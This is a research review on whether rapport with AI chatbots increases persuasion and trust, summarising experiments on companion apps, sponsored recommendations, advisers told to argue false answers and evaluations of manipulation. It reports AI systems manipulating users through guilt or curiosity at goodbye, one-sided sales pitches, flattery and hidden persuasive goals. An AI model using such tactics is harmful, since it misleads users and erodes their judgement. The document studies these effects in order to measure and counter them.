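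A study of charitable giving shows the same gap between correlation and cause. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and emotional style. People who trusted their chatbot more gave more. Yet people tended to give more to the pessimistic chatbots, even though they found them less trustworthy and less competent. The chatbot's overall personality had no clear effect on donations.

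### Experiments that found an increase

In Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, participants chatted with two AI agents, one trying to persuade them and the other apparently a fellow target of the persuasion. Participants changed their attitudes most when the second agent was persuaded and the conversation had begun with an icebreaker, and less when the second agent wasn't persuaded. The icebreaker may have created some rapport, but it seems to have strengthened people's tendency to go along with others rather than persuaded them by itself.

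*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in a study of romance scams. For a week, 22 people texted two partners they believed were human. One was a person trained in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent with similar instructions. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and about four (18%) agreed when the human did. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

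This result fits the idea that a bond makes people easier to persuade, but the study did not vary the bond on its own. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners also chatted as part of their job and may have put in less effort. Because participants thought the AI was a person, the result is weak evidence about people who know they are talking to software.

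Several differences could explain why a week of texting seemed to work when emojis did not. Participants in the emoji study judged a flood budget, which calls for accuracy, while the request in the scam study was to install an app as a favour to a friend, and most research on liking also involves favours. The scam study also included much more rapport-building, with an attentive partner who asked about the participant's life, and lasted seven days instead of about 12 minutes. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Other experiments combine rapport with argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, the researchers told the AI to build rapport and also allowed it to lie.

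### Facts, training and tailoring

In the largest study of AI persuasion, the amount of information a model gave mattered far more than tailoring or sympathy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. They instructed the models to change people's minds, then compared participants' views with those of a control group. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by about 8.3 points out of 100. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

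| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 |

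The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, then used it to pick replies. Training methods like this raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Companies already train models on what users like, and this shows that the same technique also works for changing people's beliefs.

One of the study's strategies, deep canvassing, resembles building rapport because campaigners listen to people without judging them and exchange personal stories. Models that used it persuaded people less than models with no particular strategy, but the study did not vary rapport itself.

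Rapport could explain why conversations persuade more than written messages, but conversations also leave room for more claims. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though this is a correlation across strategies with a wide margin of error. A version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

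The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a reply full of facts is no better evidence that a system is trustworthy than a friendly reply is. People may even be more vulnerable to the factual reply, because evidence is a good reason to change one's mind and few people would check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), AI models argued against conspiracy theories that American participants believed, and the researchers removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time. An ordinary dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Presenting the conversation as a debate, which should make it less friendly, did not clearly weaken the effect.

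In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, though it left no time to build rapport. Rapport might explain the remaining fifth, but so might the chance to answer objections, and the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference at all. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by about 10.7 points compared with a control group. Costello and colleagues could detect only large differences in most of their comparisons, so friendliness may still have had a small effect.

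People may follow advice on moral dilemmas even without facts or a bond with the adviser. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. The researchers suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

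### Repeated conversations

Influence might grow as people get to know a system. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Talk2AI study, in which 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with LLMs about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Their convictions changed little. Those who trusted AI more reported changing their opinions more, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of hard thinking.

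The title claims more than the evidence supports. Participants judged how much their own opinions had changed, and the researchers did not vary trust, so people who are open to persuasion may simply be more likely to trust AI. In the first three rounds, the chat window also offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the AI, which probably made them harder to persuade than ordinary users.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk with an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For a third of them, the AI remembered earlier conversations. For another third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for the rest it had no prior information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI and more willing to take its advice as the days went on.

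Personalisation did not speed up closeness. On the first day, it made people less willing to take advice, although the AI with a memory had nothing to remember yet. Instructions to personalise may have made its replies seem presumptuous. The gap narrowed over the week.

A growing bond could explain why people became more willing to take advice, but over the same days they also came to see the AI as more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues do not say which change caused which.

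Participants also received AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of them impossible. Those who had used the AI with a memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group, but slightly more plausible ones. If anything, they were better at telling the two apart, though the finding about plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

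Attachment to an AI system may increase its influence more by bringing people back than by making them agree. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, emotional conversations raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points out of 100 compared with political ones. A system that people return to every evening has many more chances to influence them, even if no single conversation is especially persuasive.

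### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Some companion apps use the appearance of a relationship to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye. Across five popular apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

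The researchers then tested these replies on people who had chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell from Jessie, people sent another 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 and stayed for about 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained much of this. Clingier replies made people angry, and some stayed to complain. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect.

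Many people answered politely even while repeating that they were leaving, as they might with a person. But the trick did not depend on how well people knew Jessie. In another experiment, the curiosity message worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. Fifteen minutes is still very short, and guilt might have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for years.

Companies have little reason to drop the curiosity message. Blatant appeals, such as a companion begging the user not to leave, made people more inclined to quit the app, but the curiosity message did not.

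### Sponsored products in a conversation

A company can also use a helpful conversation to sell things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive after the study. Some used a search page, while others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

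When a search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that also listed them first but described all books neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. People using any of the chatbots were more satisfied than those using search, so a pleasant conversation alone led few extra people to choose a sponsored book. When the researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, 61.2% chose one.

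The models praised sponsored books almost every time, and they also added warnings about the other books or described the others flatly. Customers chose a sponsored book more often when the conversation contained more of this one-sided treatment. A customer cannot easily notice it, because a warning about a book looks like honest advice. Only 22% of people in this group suspected any bias.

Telling people about the promotion barely helped. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it may have missed a small effect of the label. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

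Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that telling people the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly reduce persuasion. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation helped protect people. The information about AI in a warning may matter more than whether people get one.

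The persuaded readers do not seem to have regretted their choices much. When offered a dollar instead, they kept the book about as often as everyone else, and the share who kept it was only about 5 percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. Still, the recommendations were unrelated to the books' quality, so any trust in the recommendations was unwarranted. That trust did little harm because a random book from a list of popular titles is usually fine. The same methods could do much more harm if used to recommend loans or medicines.

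### Following personal advice

People often act on an AI system's advice after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had participants in a trial of 2,302 UK adults discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Afterwards, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations.

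Following the AI's advice had no lasting benefit over having a casual conversation with it. This does not prove that the advice was bad. Sensible career advice may take more than two weeks to help, and a general measure of wellbeing would miss many small benefits. Some people who reported following the advice may also have already intended to do what it suggested.

Twenty minutes is too short to form much of a bond, so these people did not need one to follow the advice. The woman with the blood pressure tablets might well have halved her dose on the advice of an assistant she had never used before. If three quarters of people already follow advice from an unfamiliar assistant, a bond can raise that figure by at most 25 percentage points. It could make more difference with serious problems, where 40% did not follow the advice.

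### What nobody has yet tested

To show that the bond itself makes people easier to persuade, researchers would have to strengthen it, keep the advice the same, and measure whether people follow that advice more. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same, but a few greetings and emojis did not strengthen the bond. Kirk and colleagues did strengthen it, but they did not test whether people accepted specific advice. Gressel and colleagues measured what people did after a week, but the two partners they compared differed in many ways.

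The claim that rapport makes people easier to persuade has weak support for brief warmth and remains open for long attachment. Nobody appears to have given people a more or less relationship-seeking system for several weeks and then had it offer everyone the same advice, some of it right and some wrong. Such a study should also have an unfamiliar assistant give the same advice for comparison, much as studies of liking have someone else make the request. If the bond makes people easier to persuade, those with the more relationship-seeking system should follow more of its advice, both right and wrong, and the difference between the groups should shrink when the unfamiliar assistant gives the advice.

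A month would still be much shorter than Travis Butterworth's three years with his Replika companion. Researchers cannot assign people to a relationship like that, and people who choose one may have been easier to persuade from the start.

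## Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

People who trust an AI system too much at first might correct this as they use it. If they rely on it less whenever its advice turns out badly, their trust will come to depend on how good the advice is, and will then be warranted on the causal definition. The most direct test so far found that this happens when people learn the right answer after each conversation, but found almost no sign of it when they don't.

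### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

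Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser and answered each one again. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but most were much shorter. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, allowed it to say false things, and warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

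The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

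| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participants sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participants sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who received feedback followed the adviser with the good record much more often, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference for those who did not. The gap between 38% and 48% without feedback is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not.

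Even with feedback, learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser be wrong four times still sided with it 61% of the time. About 40% would have switched by chance, since these were the questions they felt least sure about. They rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice from a source they said they would not rely on.

Liking depended on feedback too. In the third experiment, participants who received feedback found the always-right adviser more likeable than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the difference was not significant. Liking a system can therefore become evidence of its accuracy, at least over five conversations, but here it did so only when someone told participants who had been right.

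A good record also made people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, every final conversation had the adviser argue for a wrong answer with someone who had confidently given the correct one. Two thirds of those who had seen it be right four times gave up their correct answer. Outside a laboratory, a good record is usually a sensible reason to expect more good advice, but not if the system is honest only when little is at stake.

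### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and mostly lost trust when they saw it fail. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, an AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%. That rise was not significant, but a comparison that better accounted for whether the advice was true did find a significant rise. Among people whose AI adviser had been right half the time, the final figure was 55%.

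A standard model of learning gives one reason why failures might matter more. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a version of it to describe how people adjust to an AI system. In simplified form:

change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. For someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time, a success exceeds expectations by 0.2 and a failure falls short by 0.8. At the same learning rate, one failure lowers trust as much as four successes raise it. But if the person mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, it enters the formula as a success, and trust goes up slightly.

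With immediate feedback, people can also learn when to trust a system. In an experiment that took about nine minutes, Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an AI system's judgement of which colour was most common among moving dots, along with its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right and then found out. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but 19% in the last ten of fifty.

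When the researchers reversed the confidence scores so that a confident AI was usually wrong, participants found the pattern harder to learn, and 44% were still doing poorly near the end. Someone who assumes that a fluent, certain answer is a good one may keep assuming so despite considerable evidence against it.

Seeing how forecasts turn out does not always change how much people say they trust them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 forecasts of rain or loan repayment and showed them the outcome after each one. Some people saw probabilities that closely matched the real frequencies, and others saw less accurate ones. In one version, the researchers drew the outcomes at random. Stated trust did not noticeably differ between the versions, but people's decisions followed some forecasts more closely than others. Twenty uncertain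 events may be too few for people to notice that a 70% forecast should have been 80%, whereas a wrong answer to a physics question is obvious once someone points it out.

### Doubting a claim without doubting its source

Even without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants resisted some of the false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants sided with the AI in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several false claims were no warier of the same adviser in the final conversation. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

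Arguing for the truth gave AI advisers only a small advantage overall. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the advice was independent of the adviser's record, and found that advisers succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident beforehand and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. True answers therefore had the least advantage when people were unsure, which is usually when they consult an AI system.

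Part of this advantage may have come from GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoning its assigned answer, almost always when that answer was false. Without the conversations where this happened, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may therefore give users fewer hints that it is defending a false answer.

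Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When the adviser flattered people in its opening message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how they had begun the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have been the cause. GPT-5 was also very persuasive, though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

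People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. This is a reason to doubt that expertise alone protects people from a fluent adviser, though most participants were students and few claimed advanced knowledge.

### Telling a mistake from a deception

Participants who received feedback in the first experiment could tell that the always-wrong adviser was often wrong, but not why. They rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. It was following instructions, and could have answered the questions correctly without them. In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but followed its advice just as often.

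Error and deception call for different responses. If a system makes honest mistakes about medicines, its good record on recipes is still evidence that its recipes are reliable, and a user can learn which subjects to check. If it is trying to mislead people, it can be accurate on everything they are able to check and lie about the rest. Its record would then be weak evidence about its answers to the questions that matter most. A user who mistakes deception for error may keep trusting the system on subjects where they have not yet found a false answer.

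### Human advisers and one-line hints

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was human. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, so its lead did not depend on a better record or a longer acquaintance.

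This result doesn't show that people trust AI systems more than doctors or friends. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

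Only the AI benefited from a good record. It succeeded in 90% of final conversations after being right every time, and in 55% after being right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly, and so got less credit for them.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett report that people considered human advisers more trustworthy in everyday moral dilemmas but found the AI's advice just as persuasive. Asking people whom they trust is therefore a poor way to find out whose advice they will take.

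To see how much of the effect came from conversation, Jones and colleagues gave some participants in the third experiment only a one-line hint stating an answer. Hints persuaded people 17% of the time and conversations 42%. With feedback, though, people also followed hints more often when the source had been right before (25%) than when it had been wrong (6%). They may have learned how reliable the source was, which doesn't require rapport.

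Jones and colleagues' experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. Most participants were American students, and nobody earned money for being right. All five conversations took place in one sitting, which left little time for a bond to form. The researchers measured persuasion immediately, so some people may have changed their minds back later. Real systems also generate their own answers, and their mistakes are usually unintended. Most importantly, the adviser agreed with participants exactly half the time in the first four conversations and always disagreed in the last. Many real systems agree with their users much more often, and older research suggests that people judge advisers by agreement when they have no feedback.

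### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Researchers studied trust in automated systems long before chatbots. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) recounts Lee and See's 2004 argument that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. In the classic experiments, people accepted or overrode a single recommendation. But chatbot users rephrase questions and combine parts of several replies, so they may find it hard to say afterwards which advice they followed, let alone whether it was right.

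Later experiments found that people can trust computers too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst and co-authors described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer less than its performance justifies, especially after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019 Logg and co-authors described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give a computer's advice more weight than a person's. These findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and react strongly to visible failures. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites similar evidence that an obvious error sharply reduces trust and that later corrections only partly restore it.

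Psychologists have also found that people can sometimes recognise a good adviser without feedback. In a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people estimated the years of historical events and then saw someone else's estimates. Dating the American constitution to 1450, for example, would have shown that an adviser was unreliable. Questions with only two options offer fewer such clues, and a language model can make a wrong answer sound plausible.

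Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain another way to judge an adviser. If two people form independent opinions on a question with two possible answers, then:

chance that they agree = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *a* is how often the person is right and *b* is how often the adviser is right. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. Agreement is therefore a weak but real sign of accuracy. In the first experiment, people judged which of two boxes held more dots, and more accurate advisers influenced them more even when they got no feedback.

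The method fails for people who are only guessing. If *a* is 50%, every adviser agrees with them half the time, however accurate the adviser is. Jones and colleagues' participants were in this position, because they had been wrong about exactly half the questions in the first four conversations. Many people who ask an AI system about something unfamiliar would probably do little better than chance on their own.

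It also fails when the adviser's opinion is not independent. In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately, so that some advisers were right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and for others the figures were reversed. Without feedback, people's stated trust followed agreement, not accuracy. How far they changed their answers depended on both, but more on agreement. Even with feedback, when two advisers were equally accurate, people put more trust in the one who agreed with them more often.

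One of these advisers agreed with people slightly more often when they were wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so its agreement should have made them a little less confident. A sycophantic AI system can mislead its users in the same way if it endorses mistakes as readily as correct beliefs. They would mistake its frequent agreement for accuracy.

### Where feedback is missing

Programmers get some of the best feedback on an AI system's work. The code it writes either runs or produces an error, usually within seconds, and a test can show whether the result is correct. But a program can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. A programmer deciding whether to trust the system may therefore have good evidence about whether its code works but little about whether it is safe.

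Advice about relationships and politics is harder to check. Someone who leaves a partner on an AI system's advice never finds out what staying would have been like. People who vote for a policy may still be arguing about its effects decades later, and an election result doesn't show whether the winning side was right.

Feedback in personal matters is sometimes quick. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who regretted acting on Claude's advice had typically sent romantic or family messages that it had drafted, and many regretted them at once, often after a rejection or a quarrel. But most of those who had acted on a conspiracy theory or other false belief that Claude had endorsed went on believing it. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to pose a moderate or severe risk to the user's judgement, at about 8%, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for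 software development. Lack of feedback is one possible reason for these differences, and another is that personal questions involve values and emotions more than programming does.

For the woman with the blood pressure tablets, feedback could be worse than none, because it could teach her to trust bad advice. If halving the dose stops the dizziness, she will feel better within days and probably trust the assistant more. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so she will not feel it if the lower dose is too weak.

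Rapport is also more likely to grow in conversations like hers than in debugging. People disclose more when they talk about their troubles, and a sympathetic reply is welcome whether or not the advice is sound. They may then judge the advice by how the conversation felt. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes users who came to trust a companion's judgement after it had repeatedly supported them. One man kept returning to a chatbot called Psychologist for guidance about a girl he liked. Such support is a reason to expect more support, but not good judgement about the girl.

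Rapport does not always grow, however. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people also found relationship-seeking models less engaging over the month. Losing interest may protect some users, but it does not teach them how far to trust a system, because a boring system can still be accurate.

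People can get feedback on a system by checking what it says, but many don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and let them look things up. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answers. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral.

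Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, so a second system was unlikely to repeat them. Two real systems trained on similar text might make the same mistake, and their agreement would be as misleading as that of Pescetelli and Yeung's more agreeable advisers.

The woman could check her assistant's advice with a home blood pressure monitor or a call to her doctor. But if she behaves like the people in that experiment, the more she trusts the assistant, the less likely she is to check.

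## Tests that separate earned trust from persuadability

Someone who likes an AI system and follows its advice may be responding to how good the advice is or to how pleasant the system is. Researchers can separate the two by varying the system's friendliness and accuracy independently, assigning people to the different versions at random, and measuring how much each change affects people's reliance on the system.

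### Crossing rapport with reliability

The basic experiment needs four groups. Two groups use a system that builds a lot of rapport, and two use one that builds little. Within each pair, one group's system is usually right and the other's is often wrong. The table gives invented figures for how often each group would follow its system's advice in two extreme cases.

| System | If trust is earned | If people are only persuadable |
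|---|---|---|
| High rapport, reliable | 80% | 80% |
| High rapport, unreliable | 40% | 80% |
| Low rapport, reliable | 80% | 40% |
| Low rapport, unreliable | 40% | 40% |

Users whose trust is earned rely on a system according to how reliable it is, while persuadable users rely on it according to their rapport with it. Both groups would rely on a friendly, accurate system, so a company that studies only such a product cannot tell which kind of trust its users have. Real results would probably fall between these extremes.

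People might follow the accurate system more often because good answers are more convincing, without having learned anything about the system. To check this, researchers can finish by giving every group the same answers, some right and some wrong. If people who used the accurate system follow more of these final answers, they have learned from its record. But they may follow more of the wrong ones too, as happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so researchers also need to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

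What people thought before they got the advice also matters. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the system's. Researchers can ask for a first answer and count only the cases where it disagrees with the system's, but people who have committed to an answer may be slower to change their minds than those who ask a chatbot before forming an opinion. Researchers can instead compare people who get advice with a group who answer the same questions without it.

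Kirk and colleagues varied rapport and Jones and colleagues varied reliability, but nobody appears to have varied both over several weeks.

### Discrimination, d′ and c

The simplest measure of good judgement is discrimination, the share of right answers a person follows minus the share of wrong answers they follow. But discrimination can shrink even if the person's judgement is as good as before. Someone who becomes readier to follow everything will eventually follow nearly all the right answers, and after that only the share of wrong answers they follow can rise.

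Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates judgement from readiness. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with two formulas:

d′ = z(share of right answers followed) − z(share of wrong answers followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers followed) + z(share of wrong answers followed)]

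The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 for a person who follows both equally often. The second measure, c, measures how readily someone follows advice, and is negative for people who tend to accept it and positive for those who tend to reject it.

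In an invented example, a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A user answers similar sets of questions with its help before and after building rapport with it.

| | Before rapport | After rapport |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 560 of 700 (80%) | 644 of 700 (92%) |
| Wrong answers followed | 120 of 300 (40%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 22 points |
| d′ | 1.09 | 0.88 |
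| c | −0.29 | −0.96 |

The user now follows 84 more right answers and 90 more wrong ones. Most of the change is in the user's readiness to follow answers. If rapport had affected only readiness and left d′ at 1.09, a user who followed 92% of right answers would have followed about 62% of wrong ones. The actual figure is 70%, so the user has also become somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

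An evaluator who looked only at the user's results could miss all this. If every question has two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the user gets 740 questions right before rapport and 734 afterwards. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a real case in which different designs of AI assistance led to similar accuracy. The designs that recommended an answer made people, including experts in the subject, accept it on less evidence.

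Whether the change is bad depends on how often the system is right. With the same percentages, a system that was right 90% of the time would lead the user to follow 108 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. The benefit and harm would balance if the system were right about 71% of the time and every mistake were equally harmful, but one wrong answer about a medicine could outweigh many right ones about recipes.

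Berger and colleagues' model shows that accepting more advice improves the results when an AI system is more accurate than the person using it, so a negative c is not a fault in itself. A c that falls when the system gets more reliable would be a sign of earned trust, while one that falls only because the system gets friendlier is a sign of persuadability.

People can also be too reluctant to take an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and usually kept their own answer. The systems were right 77% of the time,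 so more rapport might have improved the decisions. Most of the systems displayed a verdict or a probability rather than holding a conversation, which may be why people found them easy to ignore.

### Planted errors

To calculate any of these measures, researchers need wrong answers. They can plant some by having a system answer harmless questions with statements they know are false.

In their fact-checking experiment, Yazan and colleagues independently varied the chatbot's warmth and whether its answers contained planted errors. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers, adding "Amazing question!" at the start, some emojis and a friendly closing line.

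The paper stresses that, after statistical adjustment, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about 2.1 times as high with the warm chatbot. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high, a nearly identical estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance, while the first was significant. It is therefore more likely that warmth made people readier to agree with any answer (a change in c) than that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a change in d′). This interpretation is tentative, because the effect on all answers combined was not significant, and warmth had no detectable effect on reliance in the same team's flood-barrier experiment.

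The results for trust are clearer. People who generally trusted chatbots more also agreed more with this one, whether it was right or wrong. Their trust made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out in the combined data, so trust seemed to make no difference to accuracy. An evaluator has to analyze the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately to see how trust affects accuracy.

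The experiment is a small version of the full design. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one), and six questions left them little time to form a bond. Every participant's chatbot was right exactly half the time, so the experiment could not show whether a better record would increase trust.

Good questions are also hard to find. Yazan and colleagues first wanted questions that AI models had actually gotten wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves. After the experiment, the answer to one question, which country has the most forest per person, changed from Suriname to Guyana when its sources changed. As models improve, evaluators will have to plant more of the errors they need, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a system's own. People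 may also be more careful about medicines than about forests, but evaluators can't ethically plant errors in real medical advice.

Researchers would need about 165 right and 165 wrong answers in each condition, with and without rapport, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in discrimination from 40 points to 22. This assumes that the answers are independent. They would need more if each person gave several answers, and many more to detect a small change.

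### Counting manipulative tactics and measuring their effects

Many questions that people ask AI systems have no agreed answer, so an evaluator can't plant an error, but can still examine how the system tries to influence people and whether it succeeds. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that examined both in the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

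About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier fund. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and told it not to deceive anyone in the other half.

The process measure came from another language model, which checked the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The outcome measures were whether people's beliefs changed and whether people acted on those beliefs, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and participants learned this at the end.

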